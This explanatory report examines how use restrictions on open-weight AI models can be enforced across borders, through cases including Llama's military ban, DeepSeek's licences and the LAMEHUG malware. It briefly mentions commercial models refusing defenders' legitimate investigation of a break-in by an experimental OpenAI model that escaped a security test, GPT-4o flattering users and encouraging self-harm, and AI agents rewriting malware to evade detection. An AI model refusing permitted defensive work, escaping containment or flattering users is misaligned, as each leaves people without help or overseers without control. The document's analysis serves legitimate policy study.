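# Open-weight AI models and the enforcement of use restrictions across borders

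## What publishing a model's weights does to a rule about its use

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone may download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a large model has billions or trillions of them. Anyone with the file, ordinary software and suitable hardware can run, copy and alter the model without asking anybody. People often call such models "open source", but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that most developers keep their training data and code private, which makes "open-weight" the better name. Outsiders can use a closed model only through a service its developer controls, such as a website, an app or an API (a connection through which other companies' software sends requests). ChatGPT and Claude run on closed models.

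Developers of both kinds of model use safeguards to try to stop the models from helping with crime. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, and they add filters, which are separate programs that check what a user sends and what the model returns. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, and it is usually far cheaper than the original training. People mostly do it for ordinary reasons, such as improving a model's performance in a language with few speakers or adapting it to a profession. With open weights, they can do this on their own machines, without sending confidential records to anyone else. Tse and colleagues count these among the main benefits of publication, along with outside scrutiny and a wider spread of power over the technology.

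Developers, legislatures and diplomats have written, or tried to write, rules against particular uses of AI, from military work to making child abuse imagery. Such a rule works only if someone can detect a breach and act against the person responsible. With a closed model, the developer is usually well placed to do both. Publishing the weights permanently removes the developer from that position.

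### What a developer can do after misuse

Every request to a closed model passes through computers that the developer runs or rents. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, automatically screens requests for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can close the accounts of people who send such requests, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) also lists identity checks on customers, repairs to the model and, as a last resort, withdrawal. Its example of withdrawal is a mild one, OpenAI's reversal of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

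A much more drastic withdrawal followed on 12 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an export control directive at 5:21 that afternoon barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, explains that Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers everywhere. Anthropic understood the government to be worried about a jailbreak, a way around the models' safeguards, and replied that the technique had found only minor software flaws that were already known. A directive to one company thus ended the use of both models in every country. If Anthropic had already published the weights, the directive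 could still have stopped the company's own service, but every downloaded copy would have kept running.

Closed models can still be misused. Anthropic doubts that any provider can make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and relies on catching attacks quickly. It keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days partly for that purpose. Tight control also hinders people with good reasons to ask sensitive questions. Hall gives an example in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a security test and got into Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the malicious code with commercial American models, which refused, so they used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

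After publishing a model's weights, the developer can do little to enforce a rule about their use. It can delete its own download page and publish a corrected version, but the correction helps only those who choose to install it. The developer doesn't see the requests people send to their copies, so it has no record of abuse and no account to suspend. Casper and colleagues compare the GPT-4o episode with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI published. People were downloading that model more than three million times a month from Hugging Face alone, and OpenAI could not recall the copies. The built-in safeguards are also a weak barrier. Casper and colleagues estimate that removing them may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, even when the model has been hardened against removal.

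The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users have neither the skill nor the motive to remove a model's safeguards. This is only modestly reassuring because, as Tse and colleagues explain, one capable team can remove them and upload the altered model for everyone else to download. A rule-maker who deters ninety-nine groups out of a hundred may therefore achieve little if the hundredth publishes its work.

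### Licence terms, national laws and treaties

Use restrictions differ in their reach. A licence term is a condition that the developer attaches to its permission to use the weights, such as a ban on surveillance. As a private agreement, it binds the people who accept it, and the developer has to enforce it, normally by suing. To do so, the developer must learn of the breach, identify the person behind it and find a court with power over that person. The terms are also easily separated from the weights. Tse and colleagues report that when people modify a model and upload the result, the original restrictions do not reliably appear on the new page, so later users may never have seen or agreed to them.

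A national law applies to people whether or not they agreed to it. If a country makes it a crime to use AI for some purpose, the prohibition covers everyone on its territory, wherever they got the model and whatever licence came with it, and police and prosecutors can enforce it. Legislatures can also write laws that cover their own citizens abroad, or foreigners who cause harm within the country. The next part examines how much these extraterritorial laws matter in practice.

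The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, stated in a 1927 judgment that rules binding on states "emanate from their own free will". A government that has not joined a treaty on some use of AI therefore owes the others nothing under it. A treaty usually affects private groups only after their own government has turned it into national law. There is some reason to think governments might consent to such a treaty. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the risks of open-weight models as an "area of mutual interest" because the models cross borders and escape any single developer's control. But a state can share an interest in managing a risk without accepting a duty to manage it or enforcing that duty.

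### Making rules for conduct abroad, and enforcing them there

The 1927 judgment also settled, or at least stated, the distinction behind most of the cross-border problem. The case began when the French mail steamer Lotus collided with the Turkish collier Boz-Kourt on the high seas just before midnight on 2 August 1926. The collier broke in two, and eight Turkish nationals died. The Lotus picked up survivors and sailed on to Constantinople, where the authorities asked the French officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, to come ashore and give evidence, then arrested him. A Turkish court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine of twenty-two pounds. France objected that only French courts could try a Frenchman for his actions aboard a French ship, and the two governments took the dispute to The Hague.

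France argued that Turkey had to identify a rule of international law permitting the trial. The Permanent Court of International Justice held instead that Turkey could proceed unless a rule prohibited it. The judges said states have "a wide measure of discretion" to apply their laws, in their own courts, to things done elsewhere. Many countries already regarded an offence as committed wherever its effects occurred, so the judges found it decisive that the collision had taken effect on a Turkish ship, which they treated like Turkish soil.

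The same judges were strict about enforcement. A state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless a custom or treaty allows it. They said that if a warship near the collision had sent an officer aboard the foreign vessel to take evidence, that alone would have broken international law. Turkey could punish Demons because he had walked ashore in Constantinople.

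The part of the ruling that lets states make laws about conduct abroad has narrow support. The judges split six to six, as the American judge Moore recorded in *Dissenting Opinion by Mr. Moore*, and the President's casting vote decided the case. The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea later reserved collision cases for the ship's flag state and the accused's own state, and many lawyers now expect a government to show a real link with foreign conduct before punishing it. The part that bars states from enforcing their laws on foreign territory has lasted better. A legislature can forbid a use of AI anywhere in the world, but its police still need another country's agreement to enforce the ban there.

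### The points of control

What a state can do about a published model therefore depends on which people and firms it can reach. The relevant ones are the developer before release, the host, the supplier of hardware or cloud computing, and the user. In a hypothetical case, a company in state A publishes a model under a licence that forbids fraud. Somebody copies the weights to a server in state B. A group in state C fine-tunes a copy to write convincing fake bank messages and uses them to steal the savings of pensioners in state D. Fraud is a crime in all four states.

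**The developer before release.** Only A can readily compel the company, and doing so changes what reaches C only if it happens before publication. A can require the company to leave dangerous material out of the training data. Tse and colleagues regard this as one of the most durable defences available, because nobody can restore a capability that the model never acquired, although a user can still give the model the missing information later. A can also require the company to test the model in the altered state that a hostile group might produce, and to release it in stages. When the Chinese company Z.ai brought out GLM-5.3 in August 2026, vetted security partners examined the model first, wider access through an API followed, and the weights came last. Once the weights are out, A may fine the company for breaking a release rule, but the fine does not bring them back. State D, where the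 victims live, has no say unless the company has staff, property or customers there.

Fraud is also hard to test for, because any model that can write a letter can write a plausible one from a bank. Keeping material out of the training data is a much better way to limit specialised knowledge, such as parts of biology, than to limit a skill with mainly innocent uses. Even a diligent developer in A might therefore have made little difference to the group in C.

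**The host.** A host is a company that stores weights for download or runs a model on behalf of others. If the host only stores the file on its server in B, it can delete the file, on its own initiative or under an order from B's courts, but deletion comes too late if the group has already downloaded the weights. Casper and colleagues note that Hugging Face and similar sites also struggle to find models that break their policies among the huge number that people upload. A host that runs the model has more control because the requests pass through its machines, and it can close an account much as the developer of a closed model would. If the group in C had rented such a service in B, B's police could order the host to cut the group off and hand over its payment records, and D could ask B to give that order.

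Enough people use open-weight models through hosts that enforcing restrictions there could have a practical effect. Hall cites a Mozilla report on OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers buy access to many models. In August 2026, seven of its ten most-used models were Chinese and open-weight. Customers could in principle have downloaded these models and run them privately, but they used intermediaries, presumably because it was easier. A careful criminal might run a model privately, or move to a host in another country that monitors its customers less closely.

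Running a model requires chips, so a country could also enforce restrictions through hardware and cloud suppliers. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank that campaigns for strict export controls, argues in FDD (2025) that the United States should concentrate on a few chokepoints, including advanced chips, the networks that link them and high-end memory. Khawam likewise thinks that export controls at the right chokepoints can still have some effect on open weights, even though the developer has lost control of them. In the example, if the group in C rents its computing from a cloud company based in A, then A has a second chance to intervene. But these suppliers have limited information. A chip seller knows who bought its chips and how many, and a cloud company knows roughly how much computing a customer uses, but neither ordinarily learns whether the machines are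 writing bank letters or translating novels.

**The user.** The group itself broke the law, and C can arrest its members. D can also make their conduct a crime under its own law, since the effects in D are a sufficient connection on the reasoning in the Lotus case. But D cannot send detectives to C. It can ask C for evidence or extradition, which C may refuse, or wait for one of the fraudsters to travel to a more cooperative country. Turkey was able to prosecute Demons, the French officer in the Lotus case, in roughly this way, because he had come to Constantinople. The developer in A could sue the group under the licence if it ever identified the members, but it would probably have to do so in C's courts.

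Detecting a breach is a separate difficulty, and it depends on what the rule prohibits. D will hear about the fraud because the pensioners will complain, and a prosecutor who charges fraud need not prove which model wrote the letters, or that any model did. Breaches of a rule against the use itself are harder to detect. If D had made it an offence to have an AI model draft a deceptive message, whether or not anyone received it, the group could break that law every day on its own computers in C, with no victim to report it and no company holding a log.

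### Who publishes the strongest models, and what it takes to run them

In late 2026, state A is usually China. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, an opinion article from September, lists the Chinese models GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the most capable open-weight models. The research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. But Hedlin also gives an estimate that 75% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. The Chinese government therefore has the most control over the developers, the US government has a good deal of influence over the hardware, and most other governments have neither. Like state D, they must work through the users and hosts in their own territory or ask other states for help.

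Control over the machines that run a model is more useful for enforcing a rule when the model is large. Even heavily compressed to half a byte per weight, a model of 2.8 trillion weights (the size of Kimi K3) fills 1.4 terabytes. Ten of Nvidia's H200 data-centre chips, with 141 gigabytes of memory each, would barely hold the weights, without allowing for the memory needed to run the model. Fine-tuning generally needs even more. Tse and colleagues conclude that the danger of misuse of the very largest open-weight models comes mainly from well-resourced groups, because running and retraining them takes serious computing power and expertise. A poorer group can still rent access to such a model, or to somebody else's altered version of it, but a state may be able to compel the host or cloud company that provides it. Hedlin notes that other open-weight models are small enough for a personal device.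 If a group can make do with one of those, the only point of control left after publication is the user.

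## Meta's ban on military use and the Chinese military's use of Llama

Meta, which owns Facebook, has forbidden military use of its Llama models since it offered the first one to researchers in February 2023. In 2024, a team that included researchers from the Chinese military published a journal article about an intelligence tool they had built on a Llama model. Although the team had disclosed the breach under their own names, Meta had almost no way to act on it.

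### ChatBIT

The tool, called ChatBIT, came to wide notice on 1 November 2024, when Reuters journalists Pomfret and Pang (2024) described the article in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* and asked Meta to comment on it. The article's six authors worked at the Beijing Institute of Technology, Minzu University and two institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA).

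*Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a model for open-source intelligence, which is intelligence drawn from public material such as news reports and is unrelated to open-source software. The researchers thought existing language models invented too many facts for this work, so they collected about 100,000 dialogue records online and used them to fine-tune LLaMA-13B, a Meta model with 13 billion weights, to answer questions on military subjects.

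They then compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, a general-purpose chatbot that other researchers had built from the same Meta model. ChatBIT scored 2.4 points higher on BLEU and between 1.6 and 3.2 points higher on three versions of ROUGE, which is not much of an achievement for a specialised model tested on its own subject against a general one. Both measures count the words and phrases that an answer shares with a reference answer, so the scores depend more on wording than on accuracy. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024), an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, includes a more telling example from the article. When the team asked about the United States Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT described its work accurately and Vicuna got it wrong.

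The team hoped to extend ChatBIT to strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions. Reuters could not confirm its capabilities, and the researchers did not say whether it was in service. Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, told Reuters that 100,000 records were "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) used to train most models. That is a fair description of how much the Chinese team added, but fine-tuning needs little data because the base model, which Meta had paid to train, has already learned the language.

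Besides ChatBIT, Cheung describes researchers at the state aircraft maker AVIC who used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar. They reported that it raised their scores in a simulation by roughly 25 to 31 percent. Researchers at the arms manufacturer Norinco explored using Llama 2 to control simulated troops in training exercises. These are all research projects, and none of them proves that the PLA fielded a weapon containing Llama.

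### The clause and Meta's reply

The terms that covered ChatBIT depend on which Llama model it was built on. Pomfret and Pang identify the model as Llama 2 13B, released in February 2023, but Meta released the original LLaMA that February and Llama 2 in July. The Chinese abstract also names LLaMA-13B, so the original model is much more likely to be the base. Meta had offered it only to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, users of the internet forum 4chan leaked the whole package a week after its release. Reuters did not report how the Chinese team got its copy, and the team may never have dealt with Meta.

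Meta's *LLaMA License Agreement*, which came with the original model, barred use for surveillance and for "military purposes or in the service of nuclear technology". The later *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy*, which applied to the AVIC and Norinco work, prohibits uses related to "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". This wording appears in a list of activities that present a risk of death or bodily harm, so a lawyer might argue that it doesn't cover a tool for answering questions. That argument looks weak because the list includes espionage, and it could not be made under the earlier licence.

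Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any use by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Meta also said it took measures to prevent misuse. It did not tell Reuters of any plan to sue.

Three days later, on Monday 4 November, Meta opened Llama to US defence and national security agencies and to contractors including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Clegg (2024), Meta's president of global affairs, announced the change in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*. One contractor, Scale AI, was fine-tuning Llama to help plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities. Fortune (2024) noted that Llama's licence prohibited military use. Engadget's *Meta opens its Llama AI models to government agencies for national security* reports, citing Bloomberg, that Meta gave similar access to Britain, Canada, Australia and New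 Zealand.

Clegg presented the decision as a way to help the United States compete with China and did not mention ChatBIT, so it is unclear whether the Reuters report influenced it. Meta could legally make this exception and keep its general ban, because an owner can give one customer a permission that it withholds from everyone else. In practice, though, the ban now applied only to military work by those Meta had not approved. The same wording appears in Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, for a model released in 2025.

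### What Meta could have done in court

To sue for breach of contract, Meta would first have to show that the researchers had agreed to the licence terms. Under both licences, a person accepts the terms by clicking "I Accept" or by using the model. American courts generally look for evidence that the user had notice of the terms, which is easy to produce if the user clicked but hard if they downloaded a leaked copy. Meta would also have trouble proving a loss because it charged nothing for the model, although the original licence requires users to cover certain losses and legal costs caused by their violations.

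Both licences send disputes to courts in California, where the PLA could plead immunity. The US Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 generally protects foreign states from lawsuits, with an exception for commercial activity that has a sufficient connection to the United States. Meta might have an argument under this exception, because the Act defines commercial activity by its nature rather than its purpose, and companies routinely license software. But the Act also protects a foreign state's military property from seizure, so even if Meta won, it probably could not collect the judgment.

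A copyright claim does not depend on an agreement, because anyone who copies a protected work without permission infringes, including someone who found it on 4chan. In the original licence, Meta granted rights "subject to" the user's compliance with the restrictions, so it could argue that it never permitted copying for military purposes. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) notes that courts have enforced the conditions of open-source software licences through copyright.

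It is doubtful, however, that copyright protects weights at all. American copyright law requires a human author and some creative choice, regardless of how much effort or money went into the work. An automatic procedure set the 13 billion numbers in LLaMA-13B by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce the model's errors in predicting text, and nobody at Meta chose them. Meta could answer that its engineers chose the design, the training data and the settings, and that copyright already protects compiled programs, which are also files produced by a machine. The comparison is imperfect, because a compiler translates instructions that a programmer wrote, and no programmer wrote what the weights contain.

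Copyright is also territorial. American law does not ordinarily cover copies made entirely in China, so Meta would have to show that Chinese law protects weights too.

The original Llama licence ends automatically on any breach. Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023) lets Meta end the licence of a user who breaks the terms, and the user must then delete the model. Termination strengthens a later copyright claim because the user can no longer claim to have permission, but it does not stop the PLA from running its copy.

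Since the researchers, their computers and their money are in China, Meta would eventually need to go to a Chinese court. Its licences send disputes to California's courts, so it would struggle to bring the contract claim in China first. It could ask a Chinese court to recognise a Californian judgment, but no treaty between the two countries requires this, and Chinese courts have recognised American judgments only occasionally. A copyright claim could start in China, if the weights qualify for copyright. But the Communist Party controls both the PLA and the courts, and it is hard to imagine a judge ordering a military institute to abandon a defence project because an American company objects.

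These remedies look much stronger against a business with American assets and customers who care about licensing. Suppose a Turkish drone manufacturer with an American subsidiary accepts the Llama 2 terms and builds a targeting aid on the model. Meta would know whom to sue and could collect from bank accounts in the United States. The company's click to accept the terms would settle most of the argument over consent, so the doubt about copyright would matter less. Its customers and lenders may also ask it to confirm that its software is validly licensed, so a letter terminating its licence could lose it sales long before a trial. Meta would still have to discover the use, perhaps from a former employee or a brochure that mentions the model. A Californian judgment would threaten AVIC and Norinco very little, because both are state-owned arms makers and the United States had already imposed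 sanctions on Norinco.

### DeepSeek's ban, and how it ended

A licence from a Chinese developer would avoid most of the problems of enforcing restrictions across borders. The Hangzhou company DeepSeek (2023) issued one that prohibited using its models "For military use in any way". Chinese law governed the licence, and disputes were to go to the courts where DeepSeek is based. The licence followed the pattern of the Responsible AI Licences (RAIL), which allow free copying and modification but list forbidden uses. Anyone who passed on a DeepSeek model, or a modified version of one, had to impose the same restrictions on the next user. DeepSeek also reserved a right to restrict forbidden use "remotely or otherwise", though it has no means of doing so once someone has downloaded the weights.

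On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek (2025) released its R1 model under the MIT License, which does not restrict what the software is used for. It then released a later version of its V3 model under the same licence, according to a post in the Open Source Initiative's forum thread *DeepSeek-R1*. DeepSeek presented the change of licence as a benefit to developers, who could now use the models commercially and train other models on their output.

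The PLA's interest in DeepSeek became visible soon afterwards. In March 2025, a military unit in Anhui Province published a notice for a cyber training system that had to work with DeepSeek and offer "intelligent attack", according to Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) found dozens of documents over six months on the PLA's procurement platform that explicitly called for tools built on DeepSeek's models, a small number for a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day. Reuters reported in October 2025 that it had seen a dozen such tenders, and one that mentioned Qwen, a rival model from Alibaba. It also described a Norinco military vehicle, the P60, that ran on DeepSeek, but could not establish whether all the products in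 the documents existed. Recorded Future, a security company, judged it very likely in *Artificial Eyes* that the PLA had rapidly adopted DeepSeek's models in early 2025.

A contractor who builds a PLA system on R1 does not breach its licence. A contractor who used the first V3 weights, released under the older terms, would be in breach, and DeepSeek would be unusually well placed to object. It could sue at home, and Cheung and Lau found that most of the contracts had gone to private firms, which have money and reputations to protect. None of the reporting describes an objection. DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions, and the US State Department told Reuters that the company had willingly supported China's military. A licence is enforced only if its owner wants to enforce it, and a Chinese company has little reason to sue its own army's suppliers.

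### How often the terms survive

Licences like Llama's and DeepSeek's old one are fairly common. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, collected records of about 1.6 million models from Hugging Face up to April 2025. Of the 605,367 with a recorded licence, 62.8% had permissive ones, such as the MIT License, which require little more than credit. Another 19.0% had licences written for machine learning, which often restrict use. The study did not count RAIL licences separately, but their share is probably smaller than 19.0%.

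The team then checked what happened to these terms when programmers built software on the models. They searched GitHub, the main site for sharing software, for code that ran any of 9,112 popular models, and found 136,375 projects. They could classify 362,424 links between a model and a project, and in 35.5% of these the project's licence conflicted with the model's. In 84.9% of the conflicts, the model had a machine-learning licence and the project had a permissive one. Only 0.4% of the links from models with machine-learning licences led to a project with the same kind of licence.

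Some of the conflicts counted in the 35.5% may be legal. A program can fetch a model from Hugging Face each time it is installed, without containing a copy, and the programmer may then be entitled to put their own code under any licence they like. The result also depends heavily on the rules for deciding what counts as a conflict. Under a set of rules from the European Commission the rate was 3.2%, which Jewitt and colleagues attribute to those rules' neglect of machine-learning licences. The study does establish that someone who picks up a project on GitHub will rarely find the model's restrictions in the project's licence, so a ban on military use can disappear without anyone having decided to evade it.

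Developers often fail to meet even the light requirements of permissive licences. In their 2026 audit, Jewitt and colleagues found that 95.8% of models labelled with one of three permissive licences lacked the full licence text. Where a model did include both its licence text and its copyright notice, only 5.75% of the applications built on it kept the notice. These licences forbid no uses, so developers gain little by removing them, and carelessness is the most likely explanation. The same audit found both a licence text and a copyright notice in 74.2% of the GitHub applications' own files, so norms on Hugging Face may explain much of the problem.

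Researchers reviewed ten leading developers in 2023 and found that all ten published the uses they prohibited, but only three disclosed how they enforced the rules, according to Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024).

### Reasons to keep the clauses

Cheung calls Llama's restrictions "paper tigers", and RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, likewise concludes that enforcing the military ban remains a challenge. They are plainly right about the PLA, whose researchers used Llama without Meta's permission. But most users are not armies, and a large company's lawyers read a licence before its engineers build a product on the model. They may well reject a prohibited use even if Meta would never find out. American defence contractors had an obvious reason to want Meta's permission in 2024. The ban therefore most restricts the users who worry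 Meta least, which is a real drawback, though it also lets Meta consider each military customer before agreeing.

Licences also help developers get copies taken down. In March 2023, after the LLaMA leak, Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice about a project that helped people download the model. GitHub applied the notice to all 403 linked copies of the project. No court had to decide whether weights are protected, because American law gives hosts a strong incentive to remove material when someone claiming to own it complains. The person who posted it must then choose whether to contest the claim. Meta could not have sent that notice if it had allowed everyone to redistribute the model. Llama 2's licence allows redistribution, so a notice against a copy of that model would need to be based on a breach of its terms.

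Finally, a restriction helps settle who is to blame. Because Llama's licence banned military use, Meta could call ChatBIT unauthorised, and reporters could identify the breach by comparing two documents. This suits Meta, which can publish a model worldwide and disown the uses it dislikes, but a government worried about the PLA gains little from knowing that a contract was broken. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT License, which has no such ban. A PLA supplier that builds on R1 therefore has DeepSeek's permission, and critics can only argue that DeepSeek should not have given it.

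## A Russian hacking operation that used a Chinese model through a Western host

The researchers who built ChatBIT described it in a journal, but hackers try to hide their methods, so investigators rarely learn which AI model an attack relied on. One exception is LAMEHUG, a spying program that Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, reported in July 2025. It sent requests to a Chinese open-weight model through Hugging Face, an American host. The hackers were probably Russian and their targets were Ukrainian, so the hackers, the targets, the model's developer and the host each came under a different country's law. Only the host could cut the program off from the model.

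### How LAMEHUG worked

On 10 July 2025, CERT-UA learned that someone posing as a ministry official was emailing Ukrainian government bodies from a hijacked account. CERT-UA's *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector* (2025) describes the attached program, which gathered basic information about the infected computer, looked for office documents and sent copies to the hackers. CERT-UA found at least two other versions, one of which was disguised as an AI image generator.

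Malware (malicious software) of this kind normally contains the commands it will carry out, but LAMEHUG instead contained plain descriptions of what the commands should do. It sent these to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and ran whatever the model wrote. Alibaba Cloud developed the model, which has 32 billion weights, for programming (The Hacker News, 2025). Google Threat Intelligence Group, which calls the program PROMPTSTEAL, had spotted it in June. The group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reports that this was the first time it had seen malware query a language model in a live operation.

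The model contributed little, since a competent programmer could have written the commands and hackers were stealing documents long before language models existed. Generating new commands each time may have helped the program get past security software that looks for known commands, or the group may have been experimenting. Google found later samples with improvements, so the hackers evidently thought the method worth pursuing. CERT-UA did not say how many computers the program infected or what the hackers took.

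CERT-UA linked the attack to APT28 "with a moderate level of confidence". SSSCIP's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), a summary from the agency that runs CERT-UA, describes the group as controlled by Russian special services. Western governments identify it as part of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Russian "LameHug" malware uses GenAI to automate attacks* (2025) points out that CERT-UA gave no reasons for its attribution. Google's November report named APT28 without qualification, which strengthens the case somewhat, since Google had found the malware separately. MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a widely used American catalogue of hacking methods, makes the same attribution but relies on earlier reports.

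### Who could have acted

The victims were in Ukraine, which had a copy of the program and a criminal law that clearly covered the attack. CERT-UA investigated and published a warning, which helped other organisations look for the malware. But Ukrainian police could not arrest anyone in Russia. Russia's constitution forbids the extradition of its citizens, and a government is unlikely to prosecute its own intelligence officers for carrying out their duties.

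Foreign governments could penalize the group. Resilience Media reports that Britain sanctioned 18 Russians in the same month over another APT28 campaign, which used different malware. Such sanctions can freeze a person's assets and restrict their travel, but they do not stop anyone from using Qwen.

Alibaba, which developed the model, is subject to Chinese law. It had released the model under the Apache License 2.0, which does not restrict how people use it, so the hackers' use of it did not breach the license. Alibaba also could not see the requests, which went to Hugging Face, and could not recall the weights. China has since proposed controls on AI for offensive hacking, but these could only affect later releases.

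Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York, according to The Stack, so American courts can compel it to act. Every request from LAMEHUG needed a Hugging Face access token, a string of characters that identifies a registered user. The company often passes requests on to partner firms that run the models, but it checks the token first and can refuse the request. It could therefore have revoked the tokens, recorded the requests and given the records to investigators.

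Ukraine also had a legal way to seek those records. Ukraine and the United States both belong to the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, which lets one member ask another to quickly make a company preserve data. Russia and China have not joined the convention.

Hugging Face would still have had trouble identifying the hackers. Google thinks they probably used stolen tokens, in which case the requests were made under innocent customers' names. Stricter identity checks would have helped little, because the tokens' real owners would have passed them. Revoking the tokens would have disabled the program, at least until the hackers stole more or found another host.

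Neither CERT-UA nor Google mentions any action by Hugging Face or Alibaba, though Hugging Face may have revoked the tokens without announcing it. The same Google report better shows what a company can do when malware depends on its machines. Google found an experimental program that prompted Gemini, its closed model, to rewrite the program's code to evade antivirus software. Google disabled the accounts and other assets involved, and used what it had learned to improve Gemini's refusals and filters. An Iranian group accidentally revealed the address of its control server and an encryption key when it asked Gemini for help with a script that contained them. Google used these to disrupt the group's wider campaign.

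Monitoring can be slow even when the developer runs the model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a company's AI access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

All of these responses depend on the hackers using someone else's computers. The Qwen model takes up about 16 gigabytes when compressed to half a byte per weight, so it fits on a single high-end gaming graphics card. APT28 could have run the model on its own server and had LAMEHUG send requests there. CERT-UA would still have found the program and could have read the instructions inside it, but no American company would have had a token to revoke or a record of the requests.

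The group presumably used Hugging Face because it was convenient. It did not have to maintain a machine for the model, and a connection to a well-known website attracts less suspicion than one to an unfamiliar server. If hosts monitored their customers much more strictly, hackers with the GRU's resources could easily run the model on their own server. Stricter monitoring would be more of an obstacle to a criminal who cannot set one up.

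### What threat reports can and cannot count

In November 2026, Google reported what its analysts believe was the first cyberattack that AI carried out from beginning to end. Otto (2026) explains in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the hackers had built a system to study newly published security fixes, work out the flaws behind them and launch attacks. The system combined frontier models, the most capable ones available, with models that the hackers hosted locally. Otto does not name the local models, but they were presumably open-weight. Google's evidence included the hackers' code and a server holding data from French websites. Google did not name a group or a state.

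OpenAI learned of another self-hosted operation because one of its users was careless. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a person linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert online campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The same person later used ChatGPT to edit progress reports, which suggested that officials had gone ahead without it and that their wider programme used "locally-deployed AI models, especially Chinese ones". This was an influence campaign, but hackers can also respond to a refusal by switching to a model they run themselves.

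Anthropic could be much more specific about a Russian espionage operation that ran on Claude. Its report gives one operator's online name and says the group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It also explains how AI agents rebuilt the group's malware whenever security products detected it. Anthropic disrupted the operation and shared intelligence with the authorities and other companies where it thought this appropriate.

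A company that runs its own model can also count abusers. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. No one can produce a similar count for models on private machines, because there are no accounts to ban. Mishcon de Reya cautions that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models to avoid Anthropic's monitoring, so the 832 accounts may be unrepresentative of hackers as well as an incomplete count.

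Governments depend on much the same information. CERT-EU, which handles cybersecurity for the European Union's institutions, relied on the companies' disclosures when it recorded incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in 2026. Investigators can sometimes recover requests from the attackers' computers instead. Biasini (2026) analyzed requests recovered this way in *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* for Cisco Talos, a security research group, but the analysis covers cloud services such as Claude Code and Gemini.

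The name investigators have for a model may be wrong. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) describes a criminal tool that its sellers advertised as an independent model but that ran on commercial closed models. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic has accused two Chinese developers, Moonshot and DeepSeek, of secretly forwarding customers' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as their own. If the accusation is true, a hacker who paid for DeepSeek's service may have been using Claude without knowing it. In another case, OpenAI caught hackers researching how to automate mass phishing (fraudulent emails) with DeepSeek, but it could not confirm whether they had gone ahead, or with which model.

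LAMEHUG is the only one of these cases in which investigators publicly confirmed the exact open-weight model behind the attack, and they could do so because the program contained the model's name. The number of confirmed cases is therefore a lower bound on malicious use, probably well below the true figure. The long reports about Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT do not show that hackers prefer closed models. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, argued in July 2026 that routine hacking no longer requires the best models. It cited an attacker who had used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and judged that Qwen 3.6 could now provide the same automation on the attacker's own machine.

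### When the defender needs the same help

Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, and says their safeguards greatly reduce their ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. Those safeguards can also hinder defenders, as Hugging Face found in July 2026 when it investigated a break-in by OpenAI's experimental system. According to Fortune (2026), the models that refused much of the investigative work were Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

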